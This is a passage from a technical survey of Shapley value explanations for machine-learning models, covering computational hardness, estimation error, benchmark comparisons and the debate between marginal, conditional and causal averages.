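where V_k is the sum of v(S) over all subsets of size k. Calculating E_z for d + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for every V_k. The Shapley formula weights subsets only by size, so it needs only such totals. To get feature i's attribution, we calculate the totals for the other features twice, once with i known and once with i missing. With 20 features, this takes 40 average outputs per feature, or 800 in all, instead of more than a million.

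The average output is easy to calculate for linear regressions and decision trees. For a tree, we multiply each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and add up the results. Van den Broeck and colleagues draw on work by Pasha Khosravi and colleagues, who found exact averages for several pairs of model and distribution. One pair, which allows dependent features, combines a regression circuit with a probabilistic circuit. The regression circuit is a model that extends linear regression to a network of calculations, and the probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution from sums and products of simpler ones.

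For logistic regression, the average probability is hard to calculate even if every feature is an independent coin toss. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number has a feature that includes or excludes it, and the weights are so large that the model returns almost 1 if the included numbers add up to more than half of the total, and almost 0 otherwise. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, three of the eight possible selections exceed half, so the average is 0.375. If no selection were exactly half, the average would be 0.5, because each selection above half pairs with the one below half that contains the remaining numbers. The shortfall of 0.125 means that two selections, {3} and {1, 2}, are exactly half. Calculating the average exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the equal splits.

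Counting problems of this type form the class #P. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. NP-hardness is defined the same way for NP, the class of yes/no problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Attributions based on the conditional average are hard to calculate even for much simpler models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one yes/no feature, under a naive Bayes distribution where the other features are independent of each other given that one. Each v(S) is easy to calculate, but deciding whether the feature's attribution exceeds a given number is NP-hard. The marginal attributions for the same model are trivial, since the one feature it uses receives the entire attribution. Calculating attributions by exact matching on the training rows is #P-hard, even for trees,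 so no polynomial-time correction of path-dependent TreeSHAP can calculate them exactly unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

| Model | Data distribution | Average | Exact Shapley values in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, trees, forests | Independent features | Both | Yes |
| Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units | Independent features | Both | Not unless all of #P is easy |
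| Trees | Training rows | Marginal | Yes |
| Trees, linear regression | Naive Bayes | Conditional | Not unless P = NP |
| Trees, linear regression | Training rows, exact matching | Conditional | Not unless all of #P is easy |

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) extends the positive results for the marginal average with polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of model when the features follow a hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, each feature in a sequence depends on an unseen state that changes from one position to the next.

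The hardness results assume that P differs from NP, or that #P problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. Nobody has proved or refuted either assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm for all of #P would show that P equals NP, because counting a problem's solutions reveals whether there are any. The results rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so exact methods much faster than checking every subset may still exist.

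The hardness results also apply only to exact answers. In the logistic regression proof, counting the solutions for 50 numbers requires the average probability to about 15 decimal places. Estimating that average from 10,000 random draws gives a standard error of at most 0.005, however many features there are, which is accurate enough for most explanations.

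## How accurate the estimates are

When we can't feasibly calculate the attributions exactly, we have to estimate them, and the estimates can be wrong for three reasons. We may have used too few draws for each v(S), the fitted distribution or regression may be wrong, or we may have evaluated only some of the subsets. Using more draws reduces only the first error.

Suppose we want the conditional average v({job}) = 0.78 in the loan data, but we draw home ownership from all applicants, which gives 0.60 in the long run. With K draws, the expected squared error is

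(0.78 − 0.60)² + 0.3² / K

The square root of this is 0.203 with ten draws and 0.180 with 1,000. However many draws we make, it never falls below 0.18.

Skipping subsets causes errors even if every v(S) is exact. If we add the two loan features in only one of the two possible orders, the job's credit is 0.30 or 0.08 instead of 0.19. We can reduce this error only by trying more orders or subsets.

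### Too little data or wrong assumptions

An error in the distribution can come from having too few rows or from a false assumption. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, separate the two by asking what error would remain with unlimited data. Let v_N be the estimate of v from N rows, and v_∞ the value it approaches as N grows. The error in an attribution is then

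φ(v_N) − φ(v) = [φ(v_N) − φ(v_∞)] + [φ(v_∞) − φ(v)]

The first bracket is the observation bias, caused by having too few rows. The second is the structural bias, caused by the assumptions. An explanation with a large observation bias may credit irrelevant features, as exact matching did with the applicant's exact income, so Zhao and colleagues call it over-informative. They call an explanation with a large structural bias under-informative, because it may miss information that features share.

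An example of structural bias uses two features that record the same quantity in different units, such as a price in two currencies, with x₁ = 2x₂ and both means equal to zero. The formulas 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ both equal 21x₂, so they agree on all real data. For the input (2, 1), the marginal attributions are 20 and 1 under the first formula, and 2 and 19 under the second. The conditional attributions are 10.5 each under both. The marginal attributions correctly describe how each formula uses its inputs, and they count as errors only if we want the conditional average.

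Reducing one bias often increases the other. Exact matching has no structural bias but needs a lot of data. Using a fixed baseline avoids the need for data by making a very strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues tested this on models of hourly bike rentals and census incomes, comparing attributions computed from 10 to 10,000 rows with those from the full training set. The marginal attributions stabilized at about 1,000 rows. On the census data, attributions from a neural-network surrogate, a single regression for all subsets, were still much further from their full-data values at 10,000 rows.

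They also added a column of random noise in which about one value in a thousand was near 10 and the rest were near 0. The surrogate gave this column high importance for inputs with a value near 10, although its true attribution is zero. The surrogate had about 15 such rows to learn from in the bike data.

We can't measure structural bias directly on real data because we don't know the true v(S). As an indirect check, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from spliced ones. For the marginal average, it marked 54% of the spliced inputs as unrealistic on the bike data and 45% on the census data. When they drew each missing feature separately, it marked 76% and 69%. These percentages depend on the classifier's threshold and don't measure how much the unrealistic inputs change the attributions.

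### Two measures of accuracy

If we generate the data ourselves, we can calculate the true attributions and compare the estimates with them. The mean absolute error is the average difference over N explained inputs and d features:

MAE = (1/N) Σ_i (1/d) Σ_j |φ_j(x^i) − φ̂_j(x^i)|

For the loan applicant, the conditional attributions are 0.19 and 0.23, and the marginal ones are 0.16 and 0.26. If the conditional attributions are correct, each marginal attribution is off by 0.03.

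On real data the true attributions are unknown, so researchers use the squared gap between v(S) and the model's full output, as Frye and colleagues did for their surrogate. Averaged over test inputs and over every subset except the empty and the full one, it is

MSE_v = average of (f(x) − v̂(S))²

and, with enough test inputs, it splits into two parts:

MSE_v = average of (v(S) − v̂(S))² + average of (f(x) − v(S))²

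The first part is the error we want to know. The second part is unavoidable and is the same for every method.

We can calculate both parts for the loan data. Over the ten rows and the two subsets with one known feature, the conditional average scores 0.029 and the marginal average 0.045. The conditional average is exactly right here, so 0.029 is the lowest possible score. From the two scores alone, we could tell which method was closer to the conditional average, but not that it had no error. We could also tell that the marginal average's own squared error was at least 0.016, the difference between the scores, because the other method's error can't be negative.

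Olsen and colleagues point out that MSE_v measures errors in v(S), which can cancel out in the Shapley formula, so the method with the best score may not give the best attributions. In their simulations, where they could also calculate the error in the attributions, the two measures ranked the methods very similarly. MSE_v also counts every subset equally. With 14 features, subsets with 1, 2, 12 or 13 known features make up only 1.3% of the total but have 29% of the weight in the Shapley formula. A method could estimate v(S) poorly for these subsets with little effect on its score.

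Both measures use the conditional average as the ground truth, so a poor score for the marginal average doesn't show that it is the wrong quantity to calculate.

### Which methods did best in simulations

Olsen and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of the conditional methods. They generated eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of ρ between neighbours, ρ² between features two places apart, and so on. They set ρ to 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The outcomes ranged from a weighted sum of the features to a sum of cosines and products of pairs. For each outcome, they trained a model of the same form on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions using every subset of the features, so none of the error came from skipping subsets.

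The marginal average was among the most accurate methods when features were independent, but it was often the worst at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. When features were correlated, the fitted normal distribution and related methods usually did best, partly because the features were normally distributed. When Olsen and colleagues used skewed features from a Burr distribution, the method that assumes a Burr distribution did best, the VAEAC neural network was generally second, and the normal distribution did worse.

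If we don't know the distribution, the best method depends on how strongly the features are correlated. Conditional inference trees and VAEAC did well at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, fitting a separate regression for each subset of features did as well or better. The best of these regressions was usually projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features.

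The regression method also has to suit the model. Linear regression was the most accurate method for a linear model with correlated features, but it did poorly when the model also included products of pairs of features. For a random forest, a regression built from decision trees did very slightly better than projection pursuit.

Changing the amount of training data hardly affected the methods' ranking. The marginal average did better relative to the other methods with 100 rows and worse with 5,000 or 20,000, because the other methods then had more data to learn the relationships between features from. The comparison slightly favours the regressions because Olsen and colleagues tuned most of them but left the samplers at their default settings.

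The methods also differed in running time. In one experiment, the normal-distribution method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, nearly all of it spent running the model. Projection pursuit regression took 99 seconds to train and less than half a second to explain all 250. Running a linear model the same number of times would have taken only about three seconds, so the speed advantage of regression depends on how slow the model is.

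Based on these results, Olsen and colleagues recommend the marginal average when the features are almost independent. For live explanations they favour regression, because most of the computation happens before the first request arrives. A sampler suits researchers who want to explain several models of the same data. With many features, they suggest a surrogate or VAEAC. They expect these methods to become less accurate too as the number of features grows, but they tested no dataset with more than 14 features.

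### Larger errors for unusual inputs

An average error can hide large errors in individual explanations. In *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, Olsen (2023) examined each of the 250 explanations from one of these simulations (ρ = 0.5). The inputs furthest from the centre of the training data had large errors under every method. Even the method that correctly assumed a normal distribution was less accurate for these inputs.

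Attributions tend to have larger errors when the prediction is far from the average, partly because they have to add up to a larger number and partly because there are few training rows near such inputs from which to learn how the features are related. In the three explanations that Olsen plotted, most methods still identified the most influential features. He concludes that people who need only a rough ranking can be less cautious than those who use the attributions in further calculations.

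### TabPFN and tree-based regressions

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen repeated the simulation with cosines and products of pairs, and added TabPFN, the pretrained model that predicts from a table without further training. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, both when it used a separate context for each subset and when it served as a surrogate. It also beat the trees and VAEAC at ρ = 0.5 and 0.9, though not the methods that assume normal features.

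By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly different versions of its input. Using one prediction instead of eight cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy. TabPFN did worse when the model it was estimating was a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

Olsen and Christensen then used the same real datasets, models and test cases as the 2023 study:

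| Data | Features | Average correlation between numerical features | Training rows | Predictions explained | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features only | 7 | 0.89 | 3,133 | 1,044 | Projection pursuit |
| Abalone, with sex | 8 | 0.89 | 3,133 | 1,044 | Projection pursuit |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 332 | 110 | Linear regression on combined features |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.20 | 1,349 | 250 | Random forest |
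| Census income | 14 | 0.06 | 30,000 | 162 | CatBoost |

These are the MSE_v scores for the main methods. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column. A dash means there is no result.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal average | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel weights | 1.540 | – | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
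| Normal distribution | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 1.424 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Projection pursuit, separate | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest, separate | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost, separate | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
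| TabPFN, separate (best version) | 1.135 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The marginal average is furthest from the other methods on the abalone data, where the features are most strongly correlated. The difference between the scores of 8.68 and 1.14 means that the marginal average's v(S) has a mean squared error of at least 7.5 as an estimate of the conditional average, or a typical error of about 2.7 in the model's units. The conditional methods are much closer together. TabPFN's score is 3% lower than VAEAC's on the full abalone data, but the floor may make up much of each score. If the floor were 1.10, TabPFN's squared error would be about half of VAEAC's.

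Tree-based regressions did better on the wine and census data, where the models themselves consist of decision trees. On the census data, TabPFN scored 0.029 and CatBoost 0.026, which fits Olsen and Christensen's statement that TabPFN is "only marginally worse" where it isn't the best method. The difference was larger on the wine data, where the random forest scored 0.071, TabPFN's versions scored from 0.129 to 0.145, and the marginal average scored 0.145. The best TabPFN version was only about a fifth of the way from the marginal average to the random forest. Its developers had also trained that version on real datasets, which may have included some of those used in this comparison. Olsen and Christensen expect any effect of this to be minor, because TabPFN had to predict the model's outputs and not the original outcomes.

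The times for TabPFN are elapsed times on a graphics card (GPU), whereas those for the other methods are processor (CPU) times from the earlier study. On the full abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and VAEAC almost 12 hours. But projection pursuit took about three and a half minutes on an ordinary processor and scored nearly the same as VAEAC. On the census data, CatBoost took 35 days of processor time and TabPFN took three days. With one prediction instead of eight, TabPFN took 11 hours and got the same score. Processor time adds up the work of all the cores, so CatBoost's 35 days could have taken little more than one day on the earlier study's 32-core server, if the work divided evenly. TabPFN's speed advantage may therefore be smaller than the difference between the reported times.

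### Reducing the noise with control variates

Running an estimate twice can give different attributions, and even a different ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduce this noise by comparing the model with a simpler one whose exact attributions they can calculate. They estimate the attributions of both with the same random subsets, so the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. The correction is

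corrected φ̂ = φ̂_model − c (φ̂_simple − φ_simple)

If the simple model's attribution is 0.20 but we estimate it as 0.25, our estimate for the model is probably too high too. We correct it by subtracting c times the 0.05 error, which is 0.04 when c = 0.8. The best c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of φ̂_simple. If the two estimates have correlation r, this c multiplies the variance of the model's estimate by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

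The simple model is a Taylor approximation, which uses the model's slopes at x* and, for the marginal average, also its curvature. For the conditional version, Goldwasser and Hooker assume normally distributed features. They tested the method on five datasets, repeating each estimate 50 times for 40 inputs. With Kernel SHAP's way of sampling subsets, the reductions in variance for the most important features were:

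| Model | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% to 94% | 51% to 94% |
| Neural network | −1% to 86% | 40% to 92% |
| Random forest | 4% to 37% | 1% to 54% |

A 90% reduction in variance improves accuracy as much as taking ten times as many samples. The method reduces variance much less for random forests, because their predictions change in steps, which a smooth approximation fits poorly.

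For a fixed c, the correction doesn't change the expected value of the estimate, so it doesn't change its bias. If the features aren't normal, the conditional version gives more stable estimates, but they are still estimates of the wrong v(S).

### Error bars for skipped subsets

With 16 features there are 65,534 subsets besides the empty and the full one, and software may evaluate only a few hundred of them. We can estimate the resulting error with the bootstrap, which resamples the evaluated subsets many times and measures how much the attributions vary. But the ordinary bootstrap still gives a nonzero estimate when we have evaluated every subset and this error is zero.

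Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, corrects this with what he calls the symmetric bootstrap. He samples subsets of each size without replacement. If he has evaluated n of the N subsets of a given size, each one appears in a bootstrap sample

- not at all, with probability ½(1 − n/N)
- once, with probability n/N
- twice, with probability ½(1 − n/N)

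With 20 of the 40 subsets, each bootstrap sample drops five of the 20, counts five twice and keeps the other ten unchanged. Every bootstrap sample is the same when all 40 subsets are used, so the estimated error is zero.

Aanes tested the standard deviation estimates on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization, using 300 repeated runs to find the true values. With five features and 14 sampled subsets, the symmetric bootstrap's estimates were sometimes slightly too small, and those from the shapr package were sometimes slightly too large. With 16 features and 400 subsets, the symmetric bootstrap's estimates were close to the true values, while shapr's were too small for most features. His way of choosing subsets didn't make the attributions more accurate than shapr's.

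The method treats each v(S) as a fixed number, so its error bars leave out any error in v(S). An explanation that uses every subset of features gets an error bar of zero, even if the distribution used for averaging is badly wrong. The evidence is limited to one dataset and linear models.

### Confidence intervals for overall importance

In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, published in September 2026, Agostino Gnasso goes further and allows for the error in estimating the distribution. His intervals are for a feature's importance over the whole population, not for its attribution in one prediction. He replaces v(S) in the Shapley formula with

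V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²]

so a feature is important if knowing it brings v(S) closer to the model's full output.

The method fits a Gaussian copula to part of the data and calculates each remaining row's contribution to the importance. It repeats this with different parts held out until every row has a contribution. The estimate is the average contribution, and the spread of the contributions gives the standard error.

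Random draws would bias these contributions upwards. If we estimate v(S) from B draws and square its gap from f(x), the result is too large by σ²/B on average, where σ² is the variance of the outputs. For the loan applicant with only the job known, the true squared gap is (0.90 − 0.78)² = 0.0144, and 20 draws add 0.0576/20 = 0.0029, or 20%. Gnasso splits the draws in half, calculates a gap from each half, and multiplies the two. The halves have independent errors, so the product equals the true squared gap on average.

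He proves that, as the data grow, 95% intervals contain the true importance 95% of the time. The proof assumes continuous features and a distribution estimate whose error shrinks fast enough. In simulations with 500 rows and five independent features, the intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%, even though a Gaussian copula was the correct choice. More data didn't help, because the estimated standard errors remained too small. For strongly correlated features, he recommends reporting the group's overall importance or using a bootstrap to estimate the variance.

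In another simulation, two features were related in a way that the Gaussian copula can't represent, and their intervals contained the true value 80% and 88% of the time. Gnasso proves a limit on the resulting bias that depends on how far the best-fitting copula is from the true one, but with real data we don't know that distance.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) deals with other summaries of overall importance, the average absolute and average squared SHAP values. According to Gnasso, it uses the marginal average, so it has to estimate a regression function instead of the features' distribution given every possible subset. His own simulations also suggest that reliable intervals are easier to get with the marginal average. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, his intervals for marginal importance contained the true value 90% of the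 time, compared with 77% and 70% for conditional importance.

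## Choosing between the conditional and the marginal distribution

Researchers have debated which average to use by arguing about what an explanation is for and what properties it should have. Better estimates can't settle the question, because we have to decide which average we are estimating before we can measure the error.

### The causal argument for the marginal average

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum make the causal case for the marginal average in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. If we look only at applicants who have a job, we find more homeowners than usual, so their homes account for part of the change in the average output. If we instead write "yes" in the job field of every application, the share of homeowners stays at one half,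 and the job field accounts for the whole change. Pearl writes this second operation with the symbol "do". For a model's inputs it gives the marginal average:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x*_S)] = E[f(x*_S, X_rest)]

The equation holds no matter how jobs and homes are related in real life. A job may well help someone buy a home, but writing "yes" in one field of a form doesn't change another field. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish an applicant's real features from the values entered into the model, and intervene only on the entered values.

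Their example has two yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, that always have the same value and are 1 half of the time. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the values are:

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional attribution to the second feature is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, the same as for the first feature. The marginal average gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. Janzing and colleagues consider the second feature's 0.25 a clear error because the model never reads that feature. They asked other researchers to stop "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

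Giving the second feature 0.25 is consistent with Shapley's rule that a feature which never changes v gets nothing, because knowing the second feature reveals the first and so changes v. The disagreement is about whether a feature should change v when it doesn't change f.

Rozenfeld takes the causal argument further. For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the first feature's conditional attribution is

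φ_1 = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but that feature's conditional attribution is still ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional attributions are the averages of the attributions under two opposite causal assumptions. In the loan data, if having a job leads to owning a home, the job gets 0.30 and the home 0.12. If owning a home leads to having a job, the job gets 0.08 and the home 0.34. Averaging these gives the conditional attributions, 0.19 for the job and 0.23 for the home. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional average treats correlation as causation and is unsound whenever features are correlated.

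That conclusion follows only if we read the attributions as causal effects. The number 0.78 is the model's average output for applicants with a job, and it is correct no matter why so many of them own homes. Supporters of the conditional average don't accept Rozenfeld's premise that explaining a prediction is always about causes.

They also object that setting inputs freely creates unrealistic cases, which produced wrong explanations in the outlier experiment even with exact distributions. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which modellers can often reduce. More data would help with combinations that are merely rare. But there is no correct output to learn for a fourteen-year-old with a driver's licence, so it is unclear what a better model should return.

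### The case for the conditional average

Covert and colleagues start from what a prediction means. Most models estimate either the probability of an outcome or its expected value. If v(S) is the same kind of estimate made from fewer features, the estimates for different sets of features have to fit together under the rules of probability. For an outcome y,

P(y | x_S) = Σ P(y | x_S, x_rest) × P(x_rest | x_S)

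where the sum runs over all possible values of the missing features. The first factor on the right is the model's output, and the second is the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. The right-hand side is therefore the conditional average. Covert and colleagues prove that it is the only v consistent with the data distribution, both for classifiers that estimate probabilities and for regressions that estimate expected values.

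In the loan data, half of the applicants have a job, so the mean of v for "job" and v for "no job" should equal v(∅), which is 0.48. The conditional averages are 0.78 and 0.18, whose mean is 0.48. The marginal averages are 0.60 and 0.30, whose mean is 0.45. No population of applicants could produce all of the marginal values at once.

Some other rules are consistent with an altered population. Drawing each missing feature separately is correct for a population in which all features are independent, and using a fixed baseline is correct for one in which everyone has the baseline's values. Covert and colleagues add that consistency makes a prediction compatible with a particular distribution, but not necessarily accurate.

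A supporter of the marginal average can reject the premise. If v(S) is the result of an experiment on the function f rather than a belief about an applicant, it doesn't need to follow the rules for beliefs. The premise also doesn't fit models whose outputs aren't estimates of anything, such as the outlier detector.

Frye and colleagues show what the conditional average means for an ideal classifier, one that returns the true probability p(y | x) of each outcome. Putting this probability in place of f gives

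v(S) = ∫ p(x_rest | x*_S) p(y | x*_S, x_rest) dx_rest = p(y | x*_S)

If the loan model's outputs are the true repayment rates, 78% of applicants with a job repay their loans. The attributions then describe how well each feature predicts the actual outcome. This is consistent with what Frye and colleagues found on the drug data, where conditional values agreed with models retrained on each subset. A real classifier only approximates p(y | x), so the attributions include its errors.

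Their other argument is that models that behave identically on real cases should get the same explanation. The conditional average ensures this, unlike the marginal average, as the example of a price in two currencies showed. With the two identical yes/no features, changing the model to return x₂ instead of x₁ swaps the marginal attributions but leaves the conditional ones at 0.25 each.

This also explains how a developer could hide a sensitive feature, as in the second network of the census experiment. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can replace the model's "sex" input with a formula that computes sex from those features, without changing any prediction.

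### Why no method can satisfy both sides

Supporters of the marginal distribution want a feature the model doesn't use to get no credit, while supporters of the conditional distribution want models that agree on every possible input to get the same explanation. Both requirements sound reasonable, but no method can meet both if the attributions must also add up to f(x*) minus the average output.

The example with identical features proves that these requirements conflict. A feature the model ignores must get zero, so x₂ gets zero for the model that returns x₁, and x₁ gets zero for the model that returns x₂. The two models agree on every possible case, so they must share one explanation. Both features would then get zero, which contradicts the requirement that the attributions total 0.5.

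Real features are rarely identical. The loan data contain all four combinations of job and home, so two different functions of these features would disagree on at least one applicant. When features are strongly correlated, though, some combinations are so rare that models can disagree about those applicants and still be equally accurate overall.

### Credit for an unused feature

Whether it is an error to credit a feature the model doesn't use depends on what we want to learn. The credit is a poor guide to changing the output, since changing the feature doesn't affect it, but it can help us see who gets which predictions.

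Chen, Janizek and colleagues demonstrate this on US health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal attribution to BMI was zero. When they included BMI among the features to explain, its conditional attribution was clearly nonzero, and the other features' relative importance fell.

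They point out that this could help an auditor, because a model without access to a sensitive feature can still depend on it through a proxy, meaning another feature correlated with it. The conditional attributions to race for COMPAS, which didn't use race as an input, are an example. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), a study of models that learn by trial and error, describes both views of the unused feature and then mainly uses the conditional average. It quotes with approval the idea that an attribution should measure dependence on the information a feature carries, whether or not the feature appears in the formula.

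But such credit is weak evidence of discrimination. In Rozenfeld's formula, the unused feature gets ρβ₂x₁/2 whether the developer chose the other feature as a proxy for race or because it predicts repayment for unrelated reasons. The attribution also doesn't identify which feature is the proxy. An auditor who only wants to know whether race predicts the output can subtract the overall average output from the average for one group, which gives v({race}) − v(∅), without using the Shapley formula. Chen, Janizek and colleagues mention correlation analysis as an alternative.

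In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) looks for proxies without crediting the unused feature. He trains a second classifier to guess a protected attribute, such as sex, from the Shapley attributions of the model's other features. If it guesses better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. This can reveal biases that cancel out in the final decisions. The test will also be positive whenever the groups differ on a legitimate feature that the model uses, so someone still has to judge whether the feature behind a positive result is legitimate.

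### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right average depends on its purpose. They recommend the marginal average, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and the conditional average, which is "true to the data", for using a model to learn about the world. They ran one test for each purpose.

The first used records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their marginal or conditional attributions. They then set the features to their average values one at a time in that order, up to ten features, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

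This result was almost certain in advance. Setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal attribution, β_i(x*_i − μ_i), so no other order can do better. The test confirms what the marginal attribution measures, but it is weaker evidence of what would help a real applicant, who can't change their age and whose savings may change along with their income.

The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a lasso model on the result and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At every position, the ranking based on the conditional average had included more of the 40 causal genes than the ranking based on the marginal average. Both rankings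 did better than a random order.

The difference arises because the lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes and set the others' coefficients to zero, and the gene it keeps may not be the causal one. The marginal average gives no credit to a causal gene that the lasso dropped, while the conditional average gives it some. The conditional average also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect, which is acceptable if scientists will test the top candidates in a laboratory.

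Switching from the lasso to the elastic net, a related model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, removed most of this advantage. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that the elastic net's marginal attributions were about as good at finding the causal genes as the lasso's conditional ones. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than to switch from marginal to conditional attributions.

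Despite the balanced conclusion, they think being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. Their advice doesn't settle which distribution to use for some purposes. For example, an auditor checking a lender for discrimination wants to understand this particular model, but also how it treats real groups of people, whose features are correlated.

### Doubts about both averages

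In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) say they don't think choosing the right average fixes the problems with Shapley explanations. They argue that the Shapley value gives explanations mathematical properties that people may not expect. They also find that Shapley explanations don't match accounts of what people want from an explanation. They advise against using Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that having two averages isn't a flaw as long as each has its own use.

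That answer doesn't address problems that both averages share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with rules of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction is certain". A feature counts as relevant if it appears in at least one such rule from which no condition can be removed without losing that certainty. The paper proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes/no functions for which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

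A feature can be irrelevant by the rule-based definition and still have a nonzero Shapley value. Take the expression "x₁ OR x₂" with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and suppose each feature is 1 half of the time, independently of the other, so that the marginal and conditional averages agree. The first feature alone guarantees the result, so the second is irrelevant by the rule-based definition. But v(∅) = ¾, v({x₁}) = 1, v({x₂}) = ½ and v({x₁, x₂}) = 1, which gives the first feature a Shapley value of ⅜ and the second −⅛. One can defend the −⅛, because learning that x₂ is 0 makes a result of 1 less likely. It is misleading only if read as a statement about what guarantees the result.

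### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, criticize both averages for ignoring how features affect one another in the real world. They define v(S) by setting features, as Janzing and colleagues do, but they set the real features instead of the values entered into the model:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x*_S)]

If having a job leads people to buy homes, setting everyone's job to "yes" also raises home ownership. The answer therefore depends on what causes the correlation. Heskes and colleagues consider four possibilities for two features, and on the loan data they give:

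| Cause of the correlation | v({job}) | v({home}) | Attribution to job | Attribution to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job affects home | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Home affects job | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Something else affects both | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Each affects the other | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The third row is the marginal average and the fourth is the conditional average. The numbers in the first two rows match those from path-dependent TreeSHAP, but here they follow from an assumption about the world rather than from the order of the tree's splits.

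The method also separates direct from indirect effects. If the job affects home ownership and we add the job first, v rises from 0.48 to 0.78. Of this 0.30 rise, 0.12 is the direct effect of changing the job while leaving home ownership alone, and 0.18 is the indirect effect of the resulting increase in home ownership. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects. A feature the model doesn't use can get causal credit, but only if it affects a feature the model does use.

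Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained XGBoost on the date, the season and the weather, and assumed that the season affects the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the first day and 6,200 for the second. The marginal average gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mostly to temperature. The causal version attributed them to both temperature and season, and gave different explanations for the two days.

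They compared it with asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier method by Frye, Feige and Rowat that considers only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. The asymmetric method gave most of the credit to the season, as the root cause. Its attributions can also change when a causal link of zero strength is added. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼, but if we declare that the first feature comes before the second, the attributions become 0 and ½.

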